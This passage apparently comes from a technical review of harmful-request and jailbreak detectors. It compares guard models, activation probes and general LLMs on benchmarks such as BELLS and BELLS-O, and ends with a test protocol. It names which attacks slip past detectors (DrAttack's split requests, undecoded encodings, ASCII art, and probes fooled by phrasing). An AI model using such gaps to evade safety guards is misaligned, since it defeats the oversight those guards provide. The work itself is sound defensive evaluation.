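| PolicyGuardBench | Policy | 4.3% → 64.8% | 0.414 → 0.100 |
| DynaBench | Policy | 56.7% → 74.9% | 0.395 → 0.059 |

The improvement in calibration is convincing. With temperature scaling instead of the smoothing term, the ECE was 0.224, 0.207 and 0.123 on the same benchmarks. The F1 scores are harder to interpret because the main results do not give recall and the false positive rate separately. On a benchmark where half the examples are unsafe, a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of 67%.

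Pham and colleagues also tested whether a threshold chosen on familiar data still works in a new setting. They set a confidence threshold so that the guard would decide at least 80% of familiar cases and send the rest to review. On the three benchmarks, UniGuard decided 73–78% of cases. A version trained without the smoothing term decided only 34–42%, so an operator who had planned to review one case in five would have had to review about three in five.

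None of this shows that UniGuard recognises new harms, and Pham and colleagues do not claim that it does.

### Probes that learned the form of a prompt

A classifier can also fail on a well-known kind of harm when the prompts come from a different collection than its training prompts. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last-token activations of seven language models. They trained each probe on one set of harmful prompts (BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions) and one set of harmless instructions (Alpaca). The table gives results for three of the models. All the Dolly prompts are harmless.

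| Model | Harmful training prompts | Accuracy on familiar data | Dolly prompts flagged | HarmBench recall | AdvBench recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 16.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 11.0% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
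| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0% | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

A recall near zero is worse than guessing, which suggests that the probes were detecting something other than harm. Grammar is one likely candidate, because ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions. A probe that only separated questions from instructions would do very well on the familiar data but pass almost every AdvBench prompt as harmless.

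Wang and colleagues ran several experiments to find out what the probes had learned. They first trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count how often words and short word sequences occur in harmful and harmless prompts. The classifiers' accuracy on familiar data ranged from 84% to 100% and was usually above 95%. This shows that a classifier could score well on the familiar test without recognising harm, though it doesn't prove that the probes also relied on word patterns.

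In the next experiment, GPT-4o replaced the dangerous words in harmful prompts but kept the prompts' form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes wrongly flagged 63–92% of these harmless prompts, depending on the model and datasets. GPT-4o then reworded the harmless prompts without changing their meaning. For Llama-3.1-8B on HarmBench, the false positive rate fell from 79% to 2%, so the probe must have been reacting to the phrasing.

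Individual words also affected the probes' results. The probes had false positive rates of 40–80% on the safe prompts in XSTest, such as "How to kill a Python process".

When Wang and colleagues prompted three of the language models to say whether a prompt was harmful, the models correctly classified 96.5–99.8% of HarmBench and AdvBench prompts and nearly all harmless ones. The probes had therefore not learned to use information that was available to the models.

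Wang and colleagues conclude that the weakness is inherent to probing, since reading a different layer or using a different type of classifier did not remove it. That goes further than their evidence, which is stronger against narrow training data than against probes. Every probe learned from one harmful and one harmless collection, so all the harmful examples in training came from the same collection and none of the harmless ones did. Anthropic's probe did much better against new attackers, although its training data had covered the subject of their attacks.

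### Commercial guards and general language models

If a language model can recognise harm when asked, a service might not need a specialised guard. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared five commercially developed guards with six general models in January and February 2025. The general models received a short prompt to answer 1 if a request was harmful and 0 if it was not.

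The BELLS benchmark varies harm and disguise separately. It has 330 harmless, 330 borderline and 330 harmful requests in plain language. The harmful requests cover 11 categories, with 30 in each. More than 5,000 further prompts disguise these requests through encoding, fictional stories or automated rewriting. The BELLS score weights recall on disguised requests at one quarter, recall on direct requests at one quarter, and the share of direct harmless requests allowed at one half.

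| System | Disguised harmful requests caught | Direct harmful requests caught | Direct harmless requests flagged | BELLS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6% | 78.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| NeMo (Nvidia) | 79.5% | 86.2% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard (ProtectAI) | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
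| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

The two recall columns in the original table appear to have swapped headings, since the figures under "adversarial" match the paper's results for direct requests. The table above switches the headings back.

All six general models scored higher than all five guards, but the gap between the lowest general model (Mistral Large, at 0.825) and NeMo was negligible, and NeMo itself prompts a general model, GPT-3.5. LLM Guard caught most disguised requests and almost no direct ones, which suggests that it recognises jailbreak templates rather than harm. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, the researchers' blog post, adds that most of the guards flagged anything in a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. The BELLS score does not count these false alarms.

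The comparison was somewhat unfair to the guards. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard specialise in jailbreaks and prompt injection, not direct harmful requests. GPT-4 also supplied the dataset's initial labels, which may have raised its score slightly, although people checked the borderline and harmful prompts.

The finding no longer holds for newer guard models on direct requests. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers on a new dataset. With its "controversial" label counted as harmful, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B caught 94.9% of direct harmful requests and flagged none of the 300 harmless ones. The best general model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5% and flagged 0.3% of the harmless requests. The difference in recall was not statistically significant, but Qwen3Guard was faster, taking 0.19 seconds per prompt compared with 0.72 for gpt-oss-120b.

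General models kept their advantage on jailbreaks. The median false positive rate on harmless requests in jailbreak form was 14.2% for general models and 50.4% for specialised detectors. However, the specialised group contained only five systems built to detect jailbreaks or prompt injection. Waibl and colleagues did not run Qwen3Guard on this task, so the results don't show whether the newest guard models have caught up on jailbreaks too.

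On prompt injection, a specialised detector called PIGuard caught 92.1% of attacks with a false positive rate of 0.3%, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. The general models' instructions were about harm, not injection, so a different prompt might narrow this gap. Almost every system did badly on requests drawn as ASCII art, with a median recall of 11.6%.

Neither benchmark shows that its prompts were new to the systems tested, because outsiders do not know what data commercial guards were trained on. The MOOD team avoided this problem by training its own guards on restricted data.

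### One threshold and three kinds of attack

A threshold that works for one family of attacks can miss another entirely. *Reflex-Guard* tested its filter on three kinds of attack, with a default threshold of 0.25.

| Attack | Prompts caught | Average harm probability |
|---|---|---|
| GCG (automatically generated gibberish after the request) | 60 of 60 | 0.79 |
| Base64 (the request encoded as letters, digits and symbols) | 100 of 100 | 0.63 |
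| DrAttack (the request split up inside a harmless-looking frame) | 0 of 60 | 0.05 |

Pooling the attacks gives a recall of 160 out of 220, or 73%, which is not representative of any single attack. The Base64 result also depended on a step that detects and decodes Base64 text. Without that step, recall was 7%, and it would probably be just as low for an encoding that the developers had not anticipated.

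According to the paper, lowering the threshold to 0.03 caught all 60 DrAttack prompts without adding false alarms. Both claims are doubtful. The paper also gives most DrAttack scores as 0.019 to 0.023, which are too low for the new threshold to catch. It states that no harmless test prompt scored above 0.03, but its precision at the higher default threshold implies about 120 false alarms among 2,000 harmless prompts. Even if the result is right, the researchers chose the threshold using the same attacks on which they reported it, which nobody can do for an attack that has not yet appeared.

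Even after catching all 60 prompts, the filter could still miss about one GCG attack in twenty, at 95% confidence. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all 60 is (1 − m)⁶⁰, which equals 5% when m is 4.9%. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% at the same confidence level takes about 300 prompts without a miss. The calculation assumes independent prompts, so 300 variants of one template would provide much less evidence.

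### How the metric changes the ranking

Suppose three detectors score the same requests:

- Detector A scores 60% of harmful requests above every harmless one, and cannot distinguish the other 40% from harmless requests.
- Detector B scores every harmful request within the range of the top 20% of harmless ones.
- Detector C scores 90% of harmful requests within the range of the top 5% of harmless ones, and cannot distinguish the other 10%.

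If the scores are spread evenly within each range, the results are as follows.

| | AUROC | FPR@95 | Recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.80 | 87.5% | 60.4% |
| Detector B | 0.90 | 19.0% | 5.0% |
| Detector C | 0.93 | 50.0% | 18.1% |

Each metric ranks a different detector first. Detector C has the best AUROC because AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that would flag far too much for any real service. Detector B has the best FPR@95 because it has no complete blind spots. FPR@95 depends mostly on the hardest harmful requests, since the detector may miss only one harmful request in twenty, and at that threshold detector B would flag 19% of harmless requests. Detector A has the worst AUROC, but it catches far more misuse than the others if the service can flag only 1% of harmless requests.

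For a guard that blocks requests automatically, recall at a fixed false positive rate is the most useful of the three, provided the service could accept that rate. FPR@95 suits a first stage that must miss very little and can pass many requests to a second check. AUROC is useful for comparing scores before anyone has chosen a threshold.

Recall can be misleading without a false positive rate. Lakera Guard had the highest recall on jailbreaks in BELLS-O, at 95.3%, but it also flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% of jailbreaks and flagged 15.9% of harmless prompts, while GPT-5.4 caught 86.4% and flagged 12.5%, so neither is clearly better. A general model that answers only "harmful" or "harmless" has no threshold to adjust, so researchers cannot compare two such models at the same false positive rate.

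### A test protocol

Attackers adapt to detectors, so recall on a fixed set of prompts may overstate later recall. A developer can still avoid the main errors described above by testing in five steps.

1. Hold out whole families. To test a new harm, the developer removes every example of fraud from the training data, then tests the guard on fraud in plain language. To test new wording, they remove one style of jailbreak, and to test a new setting, they remove all agent logs. The held-out family must also stay out of the data used to fit the OOD detector, the temperature and any weight between scores. A search for near-copies can catch examples filed under another label.

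2. Match the style of safe and harmful inputs. For each request for a fake bank message, the test set could include one for a genuine reminder from a bank, with the same length and phrasing. T3's tests often lacked such pairs, because the safe and harmful texts came from different sources. If a language model writes the examples, it should write both kinds and be unrelated to the guard. In an early run of BELLS-O, a small Mistral model caught about 97% of harmful requests, some of them written by another Mistral model. After Waibl and colleagues had those requests paraphrased, its recall fell to 94%. A word-counting classifier is a useful check on the finished test set. If it does nearly as well as the guard, the test is probably too easy.

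3. Set the threshold on ordinary traffic, then leave it alone. The sample must be separate from both the training and test data. If a threshold flags 10 of 10,000 ordinary requests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from half of 0.1% to nearly twice that. Someone should read the flagged requests, since a few may be real misuse.

4. Include benign novelty. The test needs harmless requests in new languages, formats and lengths, harmless agent logs, and harmless requests inside jailbreak templates. It also needs harmless texts full of suspicious vocabulary, like the hard benign prompts in PIDS-Bench. The developer reports a false positive rate for each group at the threshold from step 3.

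5. Report every family separately. Each result should give the number of independent prompts, the recall at the fixed threshold and a confidence interval. If the guard catches 60 of 60 prompts in one family and none of 60 in another, both figures belong in the results, with the second at least as prominent as the first.
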